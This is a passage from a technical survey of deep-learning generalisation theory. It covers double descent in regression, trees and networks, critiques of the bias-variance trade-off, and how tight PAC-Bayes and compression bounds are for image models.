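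where d is the number of input coordinates and B is a constant. A smaller norm gives a better guarantee. But like the earlier theorem about kernel norms, this one is of little use for MNIST, because the exponent hardly changes with n when d is 784.

Belkin and colleagues then trained networks with one hidden layer on 4,000 MNIST digits. A network that gives each image ten class scores has to match 40,000 numbers to fit the data exactly, and the peak appeared at about 40,000 weights, or roughly 50 hidden units. Small networks often train badly from random starting weights, so below the threshold they started each network from the weights of a smaller one. When they used random starting weights throughout, the results were more erratic, but double descent was still visible.

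By the same rule, interpolating ImageNet would take about a billion weights, more than many ImageNet networks have. Belkin and colleagues concluded that the classical U is the better guide in such cases. However, the rule gives the number of weights needed to match every score exactly, while a classifier only needs to give the right class the highest score. Inception V3 fitted 95% of random ImageNet labels with far fewer than a billion weights.

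Double descent also appeared in methods other than neural networks. A decision tree splits the data repeatedly and makes one prediction for each final group. Belkin and colleagues grew a single tree until it fitted all its training examples, then averaged more and more fully grown trees into a forest. Test error peaked around the point where the single tree fitted all its examples, and fell as they added trees. They found a similar curve for boosting, which adds small trees one after another to correct the remaining errors.

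### Larger networks, longer training and more data

In *Deep Double Descent*, Nakkiran, Kaplun and colleagues (2019) looked for the peak in networks closer to those used in practice. They varied the width of two convolutional networks, the 18-layer ResNet18 and a five-layer one, and of Transformers trained to translate. In their best-known experiment, they gave 15% of the CIFAR-10 training images wrong labels and trained ResNets of different widths for 4,000 passes through the data. Test error peaked at about the width where training error reached zero, then fell again for wider networks.

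The number of weights does not fix the position of the threshold, because a network that trains for longer can fit more examples. Nakkiran and colleagues therefore define a procedure's *effective model complexity* as

the largest n for which the average training error on n examples is at most ε

with ε close to zero (they used 0.1). They conjecture that raising this quantity lowers test error when it is well below or well above the actual number of examples, and can either raise or lower test error when the two are close. Unlike VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, effective model complexity depends on the true labels and on the training procedure. Both affect where the peak falls, so the classical measures can't locate it.

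If the conjecture is right, longer training should also produce double descent, and it did. With noisy labels, the test error of a large ResNet fell, rose as the network began to fit the last of its training data, and then fell again. For medium-sized networks, which could only just reach zero training error, test error followed a U-shaped curve and was lowest when training stopped early. In some runs with 10% label noise, a large network's test error ended below its first minimum. The benefit of early stopping depends on the network's size and the amount of noise, so these results are consistent with Mallinar and colleagues' finding that it helped networks trained on noisy labels.

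More data can move a network back towards the threshold. Nakkiran and colleagues trained Transformers to translate German into English, using either 4,000 or 18,000 sentence pairs. Most sizes of Transformer did better with the larger set, but some did worse because the extra data had moved the peak close to their size. For convolutional networks on CIFAR-10, four times as much data made no difference at some widths.

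The conjecture is loose enough that almost any rise in test error near the threshold would be compatible with it. Nakkiran and colleagues don't define "well below" or "well above", and they say the width of the critical region depends on the data and the training procedure in ways they don't fully understand.

Label noise has a large effect on the peak in test error. On CIFAR-10 with its original labels, the ResNets' test error only levelled off near the threshold, but a peak developed as the share of wrong labels grew. The peak also moved to wider networks, since wrong labels are harder to fit. *Class-wise Activation Unravelling the Engima of Deep Double Descent* (2024) describes both effects and adds that a peak at the threshold is not universal in deep learning. But ResNets on CIFAR-100 and Transformers on translation data had a peak even without added noise.

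Nakkiran and colleagues think that noise matters because it makes the labels harder for the model to represent, and that any other mismatch between model and data would have the same effect. A small example in Trefethen's *Double Descent* (2026) supports this view. He samples the smooth function tanh(10x) without noise at 51 equally spaced points and fits polynomials of degree 0 to 100 by least squares. As the degree increases, the largest error on the interval still falls, rises as the polynomials begin to swing wildly between the points, and falls again at high degrees, where there are more coefficients than points. Numerical analysts have known about the initial fall and rise since 1901.

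### Why the error peaks

Linear regression is simple enough for an exact formula. Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, derive the limiting excess risk of the minimum-norm solution as the numbers of parameters and examples both go to infinity with a fixed ratio

g = parameters / examples

In the simplest case the features are independent with variance 1, the noise has variance σ², and the true coefficient vector has squared length r², which measures the strength of the signal. The excess risk is then

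σ² · g/(1 − g) for g < 1

r² · (1 − 1/g) + σ² · 1/(g − 1) for g > 1

Below the threshold there is variance but no bias. As g approaches 1, there is almost one parameter per example, and by chance the training inputs hardly vary in some directions. The data then give little information about the coefficients in those directions, so a little label noise can change them a lot, and the variance becomes infinite at g = 1.

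Above the threshold, the σ² term is still the variance, but it now falls as g grows. The fit can spread the noise over more features, so each needs a smaller coefficient, as in the experiment with random features. The r² term is the squared bias. The minimum-norm solution can use only directions spanned by the training inputs. These are a fraction 1/g of all directions, so on average the solution misses a fraction 1 − 1/g of the signal.

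With σ² = 1 and r² = 5, the formula gives the values below. We calculated the last column from the standard result for ridge regression.

| g | Squared bias | Variance | Excess risk | Excess risk with the best ridge penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0.74 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 9 | 9 | 1.59 |
| 1.1 | 0.45 | 10 | 10.5 | 1.98 |
| 2 | 2.5 | 1 | 3.5 | 3.11 |
| 10 | 4.5 | 0.11 | 4.6 | 4.59 |

For a model with 1,000 features, g = 2 means 500 examples and g = 1.1 means about 909. Collecting the extra 409 examples would triple the excess risk, from 3.5 to 10.5. Nakkiran's *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) is about this effect, in which the test error of a linear model with a fixed number of features peaks as the sample grows.

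In this example, the second descent never reaches an excess risk as low as the first. Its minimum is about 3.5, near g = 1.8, and every model with g below about 0.78 has a lower excess risk than that. Beyond g = 1.8, the excess risk rises towards 5, the excess risk of a model that always predicts zero. So the formula reproduces the peak but gives no reason to prefer a huge model.

### What lets the larger model win

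A larger model has no advantage here because the formula assumes that even a small model's features contain the whole signal. In practice, small models usually leave out useful features. Hastie and colleagues show that if the true function also depends on features outside the model, adding features beyond the threshold can reduce both bias and variance. The lowest risk overall can then lie in the overparametrised range, provided the signal is stronger than the noise and small models miss enough of the signal.

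Suppose we apply the same formula to n examples and 2n equally useful features, again with σ² = 1 and r² = 5. If a model includes only some of the features, the rest act as extra noise. With no features, the excess risk is 5. With n/2 features it is 8.5, because the model misses three quarters of the signal and estimates its coefficients from much noisier data. The excess risk goes to infinity at n features, falls to 7 at 1.5n, and reaches 3.5 with all 2n. This full model is the same as the g = 2 model in the table, but here it has lower excess risk than every smaller model.

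Hastie and colleagues also study features that are all noisy measurements of a few hidden variables. Each new feature adds information about those variables, so the risk can keep falling as g goes to infinity. They consider this the closest of their linear examples to how networks behave. It resembles the benign cases in the effective-rank theorem, where a few important directions carry the signal and a long tail of less important ones absorbs the noise. However, all these models fix their features in advance, and Hastie and colleagues warn that learning the features, as networks usually do, could change the behaviour significantly.

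### Regularisation can remove the peak

The last column of the table has no peak. Near the threshold, the best ridge penalty lowers the excess risk from 10.5 to about 2. With a fixed number of features, more data always helps. In the simplest setting, with independent features of equal variance, Hastie and colleagues show that the best ridge penalty beats the minimum-norm solution at every g. They also show that cross-validation, which chooses the penalty by testing fits on held-out parts of the training data, does as well in the limit as knowing the best penalty in advance. When the model leaves out useful features, the best-tuned ridge regression has its lowest risk around g = 1, where the unregularised fit is at its worst.

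Preetum Nakkiran and three others proved in 2020 that, for some linear models, the best ridge penalty makes test error fall steadily as either the model or the sample grows. In experiments, a tuned penalty also reduced or removed the peak in neural networks' test error. The tuning matters, since a convolutional network in the 2019 experiments still had a peak when trained with a fixed amount of weight decay and 20% label noise.

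Early stopping usually has the same effect as a good penalty, as Nakkiran and colleagues acknowledge. This fits their conjecture, since stopping early keeps a network from reaching zero training error. They found one exception, ResNets on CIFAR-100 without added noise, but no case in which more data hurt performance when training stopped at the best time. OpenAI's summary of the work, *Deep double descent*, limits its claim to networks trained without early stopping or regularisation. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025) suggests that ordinary training practice may explain why the peak generally does not appear in studies of how performance changes with scale.

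So a statistician who followed the classical advice to regularise, and chose the penalty on held-out data, would rarely see the peak in test error. The advice to keep the model small is less reliable, because a larger model can still be the better choice after regularisation. In the example with hidden variables, even regularisation stops helping for very large models, because the best penalty shrinks to zero and an exact fit does as well as any ridge fit.

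### A peak that physicists knew in 1989

Belkin and colleagues offered several reasons why earlier researchers might have overlooked double descent. Classical statisticians usually worked with a small, fixed set of features. Those who used richer models nearly always regularised them, which hides the peak. People used random features to save computation, so they kept the number of features well below the number of examples. In neural networks, the peak is narrow and early stopping hides it.

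*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) traces the double descent curve to a 1989 paper by the physicist F. Vallet and others, who trained classifiers by minimum-norm regression on artificial data and varied the number of examples. In 1990, Manfred Opper and others published the first theoretical result, proving that in certain settings the error of the minimum-norm solution falls as soon as the ratio of examples to parameters moves away from 1 in either direction. Physicists often plotted error against this ratio, so they could see both sides of the peak on one curve.

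Researchers in statistical pattern recognition also observed the peak before 2019. In 1998 Marina Skurichina and Robert Duin showed that adding purely random features to a linear classifier could improve it when the number of features equalled the number of examples. In 2000 Duin published curves from real data that look much like those Belkin and colleagues published in 2019. Belkin and colleagues knew of some earlier work, since they cite a 1997 paper by Siegfried Bös and Opper on the same transition in networks.

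Loog and colleagues also point out that some ways of fitting a model may produce no peak in error. In the older experiments, the error of linear support vector machines fell steadily where that of minimum-norm regression peaked, and theoretical results for a closely related classifier agree. Loog and colleagues credit the 2019 paper with going well beyond minimum-norm regression, for instance to two-layer networks and forests.

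This history is evidence against the idea that double descent is peculiar to deep learning. *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* makes the same point by showing double descent in a ResNet-18 and a linear model together. But the history doesn't support the textbook rule either. If anything, it means that textbooks kept teaching the U-shaped curve as a general pattern for decades after physicists had published exceptions to it.

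### What the horizontal axis measures

The U-shaped curve plots error against complexity, while the double descent curves of 2019 mostly plot it against the number of parameters. Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023) argue in *A U-turn on Double Descent* that the second descent in the experiments without neural networks comes from treating complexity and the number of parameters as the same thing.

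In the forest experiment, Belkin and colleagues first increased the number of leaves in one tree and then, once the tree could grow no further, the number of trees. Curth and colleagues repeated the experiment but varied the two separately. When they fixed the number of trees and added leaves, test error either followed a U or fell and levelled off. Adding trees with a fixed number of leaves lowered the error and never raised it. The peak in the original experiment occurs where Belkin and colleagues switched from adding leaves to adding trees. By switching earlier, Curth and colleagues could move the peak or remove it. The boosting experiment involves a similar switch, from adding rounds of correction to averaging separately trained models.

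The argument is harder to make for linear regression, where only the number of features seems to change. Curth and colleagues proved that when there are more features than the n training examples, the minimum-norm solution is equivalent to a two-step procedure. The first step uses only the inputs and combines the features into n new ones along the principal directions of the training data. The second fits ordinary least squares to those new features. Beyond the threshold, adding a raw feature therefore changes how the first step combines the features, but not how many coefficients the second step fits.

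They then varied these two parts separately as well. When they kept only the leading k combinations, test error followed a U-shaped curve as k increased. When they held k fixed and added raw features, the error fell. By alternating between the two, they could produce curves with any number of peaks, including peaks well beyond n features. The peak in the original experiment is at the interpolation threshold because minimum-norm regression switches there from one kind of growth to the other.

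Curth and colleagues also propose a better measure of complexity. All these methods predict with a weighted sum of the training labels, and the sum of the squared weights measures how strongly a prediction depends on individual labels. In ordinary least squares, this sum equals the number of parameters when multiplied by n and averaged over the training inputs. Averaging over new inputs instead gives an effective number of parameters for prediction. Beyond the threshold, this number stops rising as they add raw parameters. When they plotted test error against it, the double descent curve became U-shaped again.

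We can check this with the formula from Hastie and colleagues. Above the threshold, the effective number of parameters is n·v, where v = 1/(g − 1), and the excess risk becomes

r²/(1 + v) + σ²·v

Bias falls and variance rises as v increases, as in the textbook trade-off. Adding raw features lowers v, so it makes the model less complex by this measure. With r² = 5 and σ² = 1, the U-shaped error curve reaches its minimum at v = 1.24, which corresponds to g = 1.8.

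However, this result follows partly from how the measure is defined. The sum of squared weights multiplied by σ² is the variance of the prediction, so variance has to rise along this axis. The effective number of parameters also depends on the data and, for trees, on the labels, so it can describe a fitted model but can't replace the parameter count for choosing a model's size before seeing any data.

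Curth and colleagues limit their claim to methods other than deep learning. Their explanation does not carry over easily to neural networks, because Nakkiran and colleagues varied only the width of their networks and used the same training procedure on both sides of the peak. *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* points out that the number of parameters may still be a poor measure of a network's complexity. That is a reason to doubt plots of error against parameter count, but it does not yet show that the curve for networks would fold back into a U shape under a better measure.

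### Old inputs and new inputs

Another reply concerns the error plotted on the vertical axis. Curth (2024), in *Classical Statistical (In-Sample) Intuitions Don't Generalize Well*, points out that much of classical statistics measured error in a *fixed design*, where the test inputs are the same as the training inputs and only the label noise is new. Machine learning uses a *random design*, where the inputs are new too.

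A second descent is impossible in a fixed design. A model that interpolates predicts the old label at each training input, which is the true value plus the old noise. The new label is the same true value plus fresh noise. The expected squared difference is therefore

σ² + σ² = 2σ²

for every interpolating model, whatever its size. Beyond the threshold the error curve is flat. Curth confirmed this in linear regression with 100 examples and 50 relevant features. Double descent appeared for new inputs, while for the old inputs the error followed a U and then stayed level. Overfitting can't be benign in a fixed design either, since the lowest possible error is σ² and an exact fit always doubles it.

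Curth shows that the trade-off also depends on the design, using the k-nearest-neighbour rule, a method far simpler than a network. The rule predicts the average label of the k closest training examples and is most complex when k is 1. At a training input, the closest example is the input itself, so the rule with k = 1 has no bias. Increasing k brings more distant examples into the average, which adds bias and reduces variance, as in the textbook trade-off.

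Even the closest training example is some distance from a new input, so averaging several neighbours on different sides can come nearer to the true value than copying the closest one. In a simulation with 100 training examples and five features, bias and variance both fell as the number of neighbours, k, rose from 1 to around 10. A larger k makes the model simpler, so simplifying it involved no trade-off in this range. Even when the labels had no noise, and therefore no variance, an intermediate k predicted best.

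Curth's example uses one of the oldest methods in statistics, without overparametrisation, and shows that the general claim that bias falls and variance rises with complexity fails for new inputs. She concludes that interpolation and overparametrisation produce the surprising curves only when predictions are evaluated at new inputs. Her argument supports the classical statisticians' reasoning about their own problem, but not its application to predictions at new inputs, as in the usual classroom example with polynomials.

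### Bias and variance in wide networks

The most direct way to test whether neural networks obey the trade-off is to train many copies and measure their bias and variance. The claim that they do obey it goes back to a 1992 paper by Stuart Geman, Elie Bienenstock and René Doursat. Neal, Mittal and colleagues (2018), in *A Modern Take on the Bias-Variance Tradeoff in Neural Networks*, repeated the measurement with much wider networks, on several image collections and a simple regression problem. They found that bias and variance both fell as networks in the overparametrised range became wider, and suggested that there may be no trade-off in network width at all.

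In 2020 Zitong Yang and others measured bias and variance over a wider range of network widths. Bias fell steadily, while variance first rose and then fell. Their sum can take several shapes. If the hump in the variance is small compared with the fall in bias, test error falls throughout, as Neyshabur and colleagues found in 2014. If the hump is large, test error has a peak. Label noise enlarges the hump, which would explain why the test error of Nakkiran and colleagues' ResNets had a plateau with clean CIFAR-10 labels and a peak with noisy ones.

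The variance of minimum-norm regression also has a hump, though that one is infinitely high at g = 1. The agreement suggests that a similar mechanism operates in networks, as Nakkiran and colleagues believe. They found that averaging the predictions of several networks, which reduces variance, helped a great deal near the threshold. They still describe the mechanism in deep networks as an important open question.

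### An identity cannot be refuted

Recht (2025), in *Overfitting to theories of overfitting*, objects to the way the question is usually put. The decomposition of squared error into bias, variance and noise is an identity, so no experiment could contradict it. But Recht sees "nothing that suggests these terms need to trade off", and a model could have neither bias nor variance. Whether one rises as the other falls depends on which models we compare and how we order them by complexity.

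The experiments support him. The textbook pattern usually appears as trees gain leaves or a regression keeps more principal directions, but it often doesn't as networks become wider or forests gain trees. Double descent therefore refutes the trade-off as a general law about the number of parameters, although nearest neighbours alone would refute it as a general law about complexity. But double descent doesn't refute the bias–variance decomposition, which Hastie and colleagues use to explain the second descent by calculating bias and variance separately.

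Recht is harsher about the practical advice people draw from the trade-off and calls that advice "downright harmful". He particularly objects to telling people they need fewer parameters than data points. The evidence supports him on this point, since larger models often predict better and parameter count alone is a poor reason to reject one.

His own recipe is to split the data into a training set and a test set, find as many models as possible that interpolate the training set, and keep the one with the lowest test error. Choosing by performance on held-out data is sound, and classical statisticians would agree. Considering only models that interpolate is harder to justify, because a tuned penalty beat the exact fit at every size in the regression example, and early stopping helped networks trained on noisy labels in the experiments of Mallinar and colleagues. A practitioner who expects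 noisy labels should also consider some models that do not interpolate.

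## Do PAC-Bayes and compression bounds already explain the results?

Double descent and benign overfitting both occur in linear models, so neither is peculiar to neural networks. Andrew Gordon Wilson, a machine-learning researcher at New York University, goes further in his 2025 position paper, *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, arguing that understanding deep learning does not require rethinking generalisation and "never did". He accepts that VC dimension and Rademacher complexity can't explain why large networks generalise, but he thinks two other old tools can: the countable-hypothesis bound, which he traces to work by Leslie Valiant in 1984, and the PAC-Bayes bounds that David McAllester and others developed from the late 1990s.

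### A polynomial that prefers low powers

The textbook cure for overfitting is to shrink the model class. Wilson would keep every model in the class but prefer some to others, which he calls a soft inductive bias. His example is a polynomial of high degree, fitted by minimising

(misfit to the data) + Σ γʲ·wⱼ²

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ and γ is greater than 1. With γ = 2, a coefficient of a given size costs 512 times as much on x¹⁰ as on x. If the data lie on a straight line, the cheapest good fit is that line. If they don't, the fit brings in higher powers, but only as far as it needs them. When the misfit counts heavily enough, the curve passes through every point, and it is the cheapest of all the polynomials that do. It is then a minimum-norm solution in rescaled coefficients, much like the earlier example with Legendre polynomials.

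Wilson fitted a degree-150 polynomial to simple data, complicated data and pure noise. The polynomial can fit the noise perfectly, so its Rademacher complexity gives no useful bound, yet it describes the structured data reasonably well. He also compared three models on three problems, using training sets of different sizes: a degree-2 polynomial, a degree-15 polynomial, and a degree-15 polynomial with the penalty. The penalised polynomial did at least as well as the other two every time.

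Christopher Bishop's 2006 textbook suggests instead that a polynomial of intermediate degree is best. Bishop chose the degree by marginal likelihood, the probability that a model assigns to the training data before it is fitted. Wilson attributes the result to using the same prior for every coefficient. In 2000, Carl Rasmussen and Zoubin Ghahramani had shown that a prior that shrinks the higher-order terms more can favour large models.

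His second example is a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions that is updated with the training data. It behaves like a model with infinitely many fixed features. In 2020 Wilson and Pavel Izmailov used one to repeat Zhang and colleagues' experiment with partly random CIFAR-10 labels. The Gaussian process fitted all the labels, and its test accuracy fell steadily as the share of altered labels rose, as the networks' accuracy had. The marginal likelihood also fell, for both the Gaussian process and a ResNet.

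These examples show that a very flexible class of functions can predict well if something favours some functions over others, but they don't show what does this in a neural network. Wilson wrote the polynomial's penalty himself, and he acknowledges that an unregularised network has no such explicit penalty. The bounds matter because they offer a way to measure how simple a trained network is.

### Charging each model for its own length

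The earlier bound for a finite class gave each of the |H| rules an equal share of the permitted failure probability δ. The countable-hypothesis bound allows unequal shares. Before seeing the data, we give each model h a prior weight P(h), with all the weights adding up to at most 1, and allow it a failure probability of P(h)·δ. By Hoeffding's inequality, the true risk of a single model exceeds its empirical risk by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Setting this equal to P(h)·δ and solving for t gives

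L(h) ≤ L̂(h) + √( (ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n )

The shares add up to at most δ, so with probability at least 1 − δ the bound holds for every model at once, including the one that training picks. If all models have the same weight, ln(1/P(h)) is ln|H|, as before. With unequal weights, a huge class doesn't loosen the bound as long as the chosen model had a high weight.

One way to set the weights is by description length. If a code describes each model in K(h) bits and no description is the beginning of another, the weights 2^(−K(h)) add up to at most 1, and ln(1/P(h)) is about 0.69·K(h). Ideally, K(h) would be the Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest program that produces the model. Some people object that this can't be computed in general, but Wilson replies that the size of any file that stores the model is an upper limit on it, apart from small corrections. He answers the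 objection that the prior may be wrong by pointing out that the bound holds for any prior fixed in advance. Neither the data nor the training method has to follow the prior, and a badly chosen one only loosens the bound.

The table applies the formula to 50,000 images in ten classes, such as CIFAR-10. This is our own arithmetic, and it ignores δ.

| Model | Length in bits | Amount added to the training error |
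|---|---|---|
| Small Inception network, 32 bits per weight | 53 million | 19 |
| Any model that reproduces fully random labels | about 166,000 | 1.07 |
| A network compressed to 8,000 bits | 8,000 | 0.24 |

The middle row does not depend on the type of model. A label chosen at random from ten classes carries log₂10, or about 3.32, bits of information, so 50,000 labels carry about 166,000 bits. Anyone with the images and a model that fits them exactly could recover every label, so the model is itself a description of the labels. Lotfi, Finzi and colleagues (2022) explain in *PAC-Bayes Compression Bounds So Tight That They Can Explain Generalization* why this description is unlikely to be much shorter than 166,000 bits. There are far fewer short descriptions than possible labellings, and the chance that a random labelling has a description that saves c bits is below 2^(1−c). For 20 bits, the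 chance is less than one in 500,000.

The bound therefore passes the test Zhang and colleagues set in 2021, because it can be informative for real labels and is always vacuous for random ones.

For a model with no training errors there is a tighter version. A model with true risk L classifies all n examples correctly with probability (1 − L)ⁿ. Setting this equal to P(h), and again ignoring δ, gives

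L(h) ≤ 1 − P(h)^(1/n)

A classifier that fits the training data exactly and takes 8,000 bits to describe then has a true error of at most about 10.5%. For random labels, P(h) is about 10^(−n), so the bound is 90%, which equals the error of guessing.

### From one model to many

PAC-Bayes bounds replace the single model with a probability distribution Q over models, and predict with a model drawn afresh from Q each time. A common version is

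average L under Q ≤ average L̂ under Q + √( (KL(Q‖P) + ln(n/δ) + 2) / (2n − 1) )

The Kullback–Leibler divergence KL(Q‖P) measures how far Q departs from the prior P. If P spreads its weight evenly over N models and Q spreads its weight evenly over M of them, the divergence is ln(N/M). It would be ln N if Q put all its weight on one model, so spreading Q over M equally good models reduces the divergence by ln M.

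Many trained networks tolerate small changes to their weights. For such a network, Q can cover a whole region around the trained weights, so decimal places that make no difference do not loosen the bound. Wilson points out that Q can also put all its probability on one model, so PAC-Bayes applies to deterministic networks too, despite the common objection that it covers only randomised ones. The divergence is then ln(1/P(h)), which gives a bound much like the previous one. This requires a countable set of models, and the set is in fact finite because computers store weights to finite precision.

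### The numbers for image models

Dziugaite and Roy (2017), in *Computing Nonvacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep (Stochastic) Neural Networks*, obtained what they believed were the first error bounds below 1 for modern networks with more weights than training examples. They divided the MNIST digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and trained fully connected networks with 326,000 to 2.4 million weights on 55,000 images. They then added independent Gaussian noise to every weight and used gradient descent to adjust both the weights and the amount of noise on each, making the bound as low as possible. The prior was centred on the random initial weights. John Langford and Rich Caruana had used a similar idea in 2001, for networks with two hidden units.

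The results below are for a network with one hidden layer of 600 units.

| | True labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|
| Test error of the original network | 1.8% | 50.8% |
| Training error of the noisy network | 2.8% | 11.2% |
| Test error of the noisy network | 3.4% | 50.3% |
| KL(Q‖P) | 5,144 | 201,131 |
| Bound on the noisy network's error | 16.1% | vacuous (135%) |

The bounds ranged from 16.1% to 22.3% across six networks trained on true labels. They were several times the actual error but barely grew with network size. The best known upper limit on the VC dimension of the network in the table was 26 million.

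Zhou, Veitch and colleagues (2018), in *Non-Vacuous Generalization Bounds at the ImageNet Scale*, compressed networks the way engineers do to fit them onto phones. They set most of the weights to zero and rounded the rest to a short list of values. LeNet-5, a small convolutional network, kept 1.5% of its 431,000 weights and shrank from 168 to 8.1 kilobytes. Allowing for its tolerance to noise reduced the effective size to 6.2 kilobytes, and the bound on its error was 46% for the ten MNIST digits. For ImageNet, they shrank a MobileNet, a network designed to be small, from about 6 megabytes to an effective 350 kilobytes. The resulting bound was 96.5%, compared with an error of 99.9% for guessing and about 40% for the pruned network. They estimated that a sharp bound would require an effective size of about 30 kilobytes.

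Lotfi and colleagues compress during training instead of afterwards. They write the network's D weights as

θ = θ₀ + P·w

where θ₀ is the random starting point, P is a fixed random matrix and w is a list of only d numbers. Training adjusts w alone, and then rounds each of its entries to one of a few values. Anyone who knows the random seed needs only w to rebuild the network. Their best result on CIFAR-10 used 3,500 numbers with seven possible values each. At no more than 2.8 bits per number, that comes to about 1.2 kilobytes, and the bound on the error was 58.2%. When they pruned the same kind of network instead, its description took 57.8 kilobytes and the bound was 100%.

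The next table includes results by María Pérez-Ortiz and others (2021), as Lotfi and colleagues report them. All figures are upper limits on the error, in per cent.

| Work | Data | Prior fixed before training | Prior trained on part of the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dziugaite and Roy | MNIST, two classes | 16.1 | – |
| Zhou, Veitch and colleagues | MNIST | 46 | – |
| Pérez-Ortiz and others | MNIST | 21.7 | 1.5 |
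| Lotfi and colleagues | MNIST | 11.6 | 1.4 |
| Pérez-Ortiz and others | CIFAR-10 | 90.0 | 16.7 |
| Lotfi and colleagues | CIFAR-10 | 58.2 | 16.6 |
| Zhou, Veitch and colleagues | ImageNet | 96.5 | – |
| Lotfi and colleagues | ImageNet | 93.5 | 40.9 |

Lotfi and colleagues lowered the CIFAR-10 bound to 35.1% by starting from a network already trained on ImageNet, but that guarantee covers only the learning on CIFAR-10. Shuofeng Zhang and Ard Louis still called Lotfi and colleagues' result the "tightest existing bound" in their 2025 position paper, *Many generalization measures for deep learning are fragile*. More recent improvements by Lotfi, Wilson and others have mostly been for language models.

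### What the 16.6% measures

Wilson cites the 16.6% bound for CIFAR-10 as evidence that these bounds can be surprisingly tight. The bound is valid but gives his argument little support. To obtain it, Lotfi and colleagues trained a network in the ordinary way on 80% of the training images, centred the prior on the trained network, and applied the bound to the remaining 10,000 images. The bound was lowest when they made no further change to the network. Because there was then no change to encode, the guarantee amounts to an ordinary test on held-out images. By our calculation, Hoeffding's inequality adds only about 1.2 percentage points to the error observed on 10,000 images at 95% confidence, and the search over settings adds a little more.

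Such a test would work equally well for a network that nobody understands. Lotfi and colleagues, who include Wilson, themselves write that a low validation error in the prior is "no explanation for generalization at all", and argue that only a prior fixed before training can account for everything a network learns. The figure relevant to the dispute is therefore 58.2%, which is well below the 90% error rate of random guessing but about four times the error of the unregularised Inception network.

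### What the bounds get right

A loose bound can still be informative if it rises and falls with the true error. Lotfi and colleagues trained a convolutional network and an MLP, each with about 500,000 weights, on three versions of CIFAR-10. On the original images, the convolutional network compressed better and its bound was lower, which matches its better performance in practice. After they shuffled the pixels, which destroys the local patterns that convolutional filters rely on, the MLP's bound was lower. With shuffled labels, both networks had a bound of 100%, however many dimensions they used. The number of weights could not explain the similar difference between Inception and the MLP, but compressed length at least ranks these two networks correctly.

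They also compared SGD with gradient descent on the full data set, which removes the randomness of small batches. The best bounds for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 were 74.7% with SGD and 75.3% with full-batch training. For LeNet-5 on MNIST they were 11.6% and 11.2%. The gap was a little larger for the small convolutional network, at 58.2% with SGD and 61.4% with full-batch training. They conclude that the randomness of SGD may help but is not needed to explain why networks generalise.

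In the other direction, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues proved that if a method overfits on average, its models can't all have short descriptions, because they must retain information about which examples they were trained on. Their experiments, which randomized some or all of the CIFAR-10 labels, support this, though less clearly than one might expect. Even when every label was random, pruning half the weights of a 56-layer ResNet had essentially no effect on its training accuracy. Networks trained with a larger share of random labels deteriorated faster only under heavier pruning.

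### Whose error do the bounds limit?

The figures for a prior fixed before training all concern networks that differ from those practitioners would normally train. Dziugaite and Roy's guarantee covers a network with noise in its weights, Zhou, Veitch and colleagues' covers a pruned and rounded network, and Lotfi and colleagues' covers a network confined to a thin random slice of the possible weights. The formula also applies to an ordinary network, but for the small Inception network it gives an error bound of 19. Bringing that below 1 with no training error would require storing the network in about 144,000 bits, less than a tenth of a bit per weight, without changing its predictions on the training images.

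Wilson replies that networks trained in a random slice often perform nearly as well as the originals, so they are not unrealistic, and that being able to compress a network so far is itself informative. He adds that the newest bounds for language models do not rely on this sort of compression. His point about performance is weaker where the compression is severe. The 1.2-kilobyte description accounts for about 26 percentage points of the 58.2%, so we estimate that the training error was roughly a third. The original networks had no training error, and their perfect fit was what seemed to need explaining.

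Zhang and Louis make a similar criticism after recomputing the bounds for training sets of different sizes. The compressed network's training error was large, and it grew with more data until it was close to the test error. They argue that such a bound mainly measures the quality of the compression. They also found that the divergence term stayed almost flat as the sample grew, for both MNIST and CIFAR-10, and they argue that it therefore fails to reflect how the difficulty of learning changes with more data. This second criticism is less convincing, because a constant divergence is what we would hope to see if more data didn't require a more complicated model. The term it adds to the bound then shrinks like 1/√n. The flatness may also be partly a result of the set-up, because the description length of a fixed number of coarsely rounded values can't vary much.

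Zhang and Louis prefer a PAC-Bayes bound based on marginal likelihood, in which Q is the prior restricted to functions that fit the training data. The divergence is then ln(1/p), where p is the probability that random weights produce such a function. On two-class versions of MNIST, Fashion-MNIST (small pictures of clothing) and CIFAR-10, this bound ranked the data sets correctly and followed the way test error fell with more data. A popular PAC-Bayes measure based on the trained weights gave nearly the same values for all three. However, they compute p with a Gaussian process that approximates a very wide network, so their bound also describes a stand-in for the trained network. It ignores the optimiser and any features that the network learns.

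### Larger networks and shorter descriptions

Test error often keeps falling as networks grow, so a good explanation should not penalise size. Wilson says that recent bounds can become tighter as models get larger, because larger models compress better, and he cites the 2022 paper by Lotfi and colleagues among others. But that paper reports the opposite for image models. On CIFAR-10, the compressed length of a convolutional network rose slowly with its width, and the bound was best for a network with only slightly more weights than training images. Lotfi and colleagues list this among the limitations of their method and suggest that a better compression scheme might reverse it.

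They did find one sign that larger networks give simpler descriptions of the data. Storing the 50,000 CIFAR-10 labels takes 20.3 kilobytes, but a network plus a list of corrections to its predictions can encode them in as little as 8.6 kilobytes. By this measure, larger networks did better than the bound suggests. The bound also reproduced double descent for a ResNet-18 trained with 20% label noise when they kept the number of trainable values fixed, for instance at 35,000. However, they expect the bound to get worse again at greater widths.

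All these calculations start from a network that training has already found. They show that a short network that fits the data will generalise, but not why gradient descent should find a short one. Dziugaite and Roy leave open whether SGD necessarily finds the kind of solution their bound depends on. Wilson offers some ideas about why larger models seem to favour compressible solutions, but calls this "a fascinating open question". Sterkenburg and colleagues add that the bounds are tight only if short models can fit the data, which is an assumption about the problem, not a consequence of the theorem. Both points are part of the debate about simplicity, which the next section covers.

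### What happens when one label in ten is wrong?

Wilson counts benign overfitting among the phenomena that the bounds describe, and they do cover it in the loose sense he uses. By our own simple calculation, they do not cover the strict sense, which requires near-optimal predictions after an exact fit to noisy labels.

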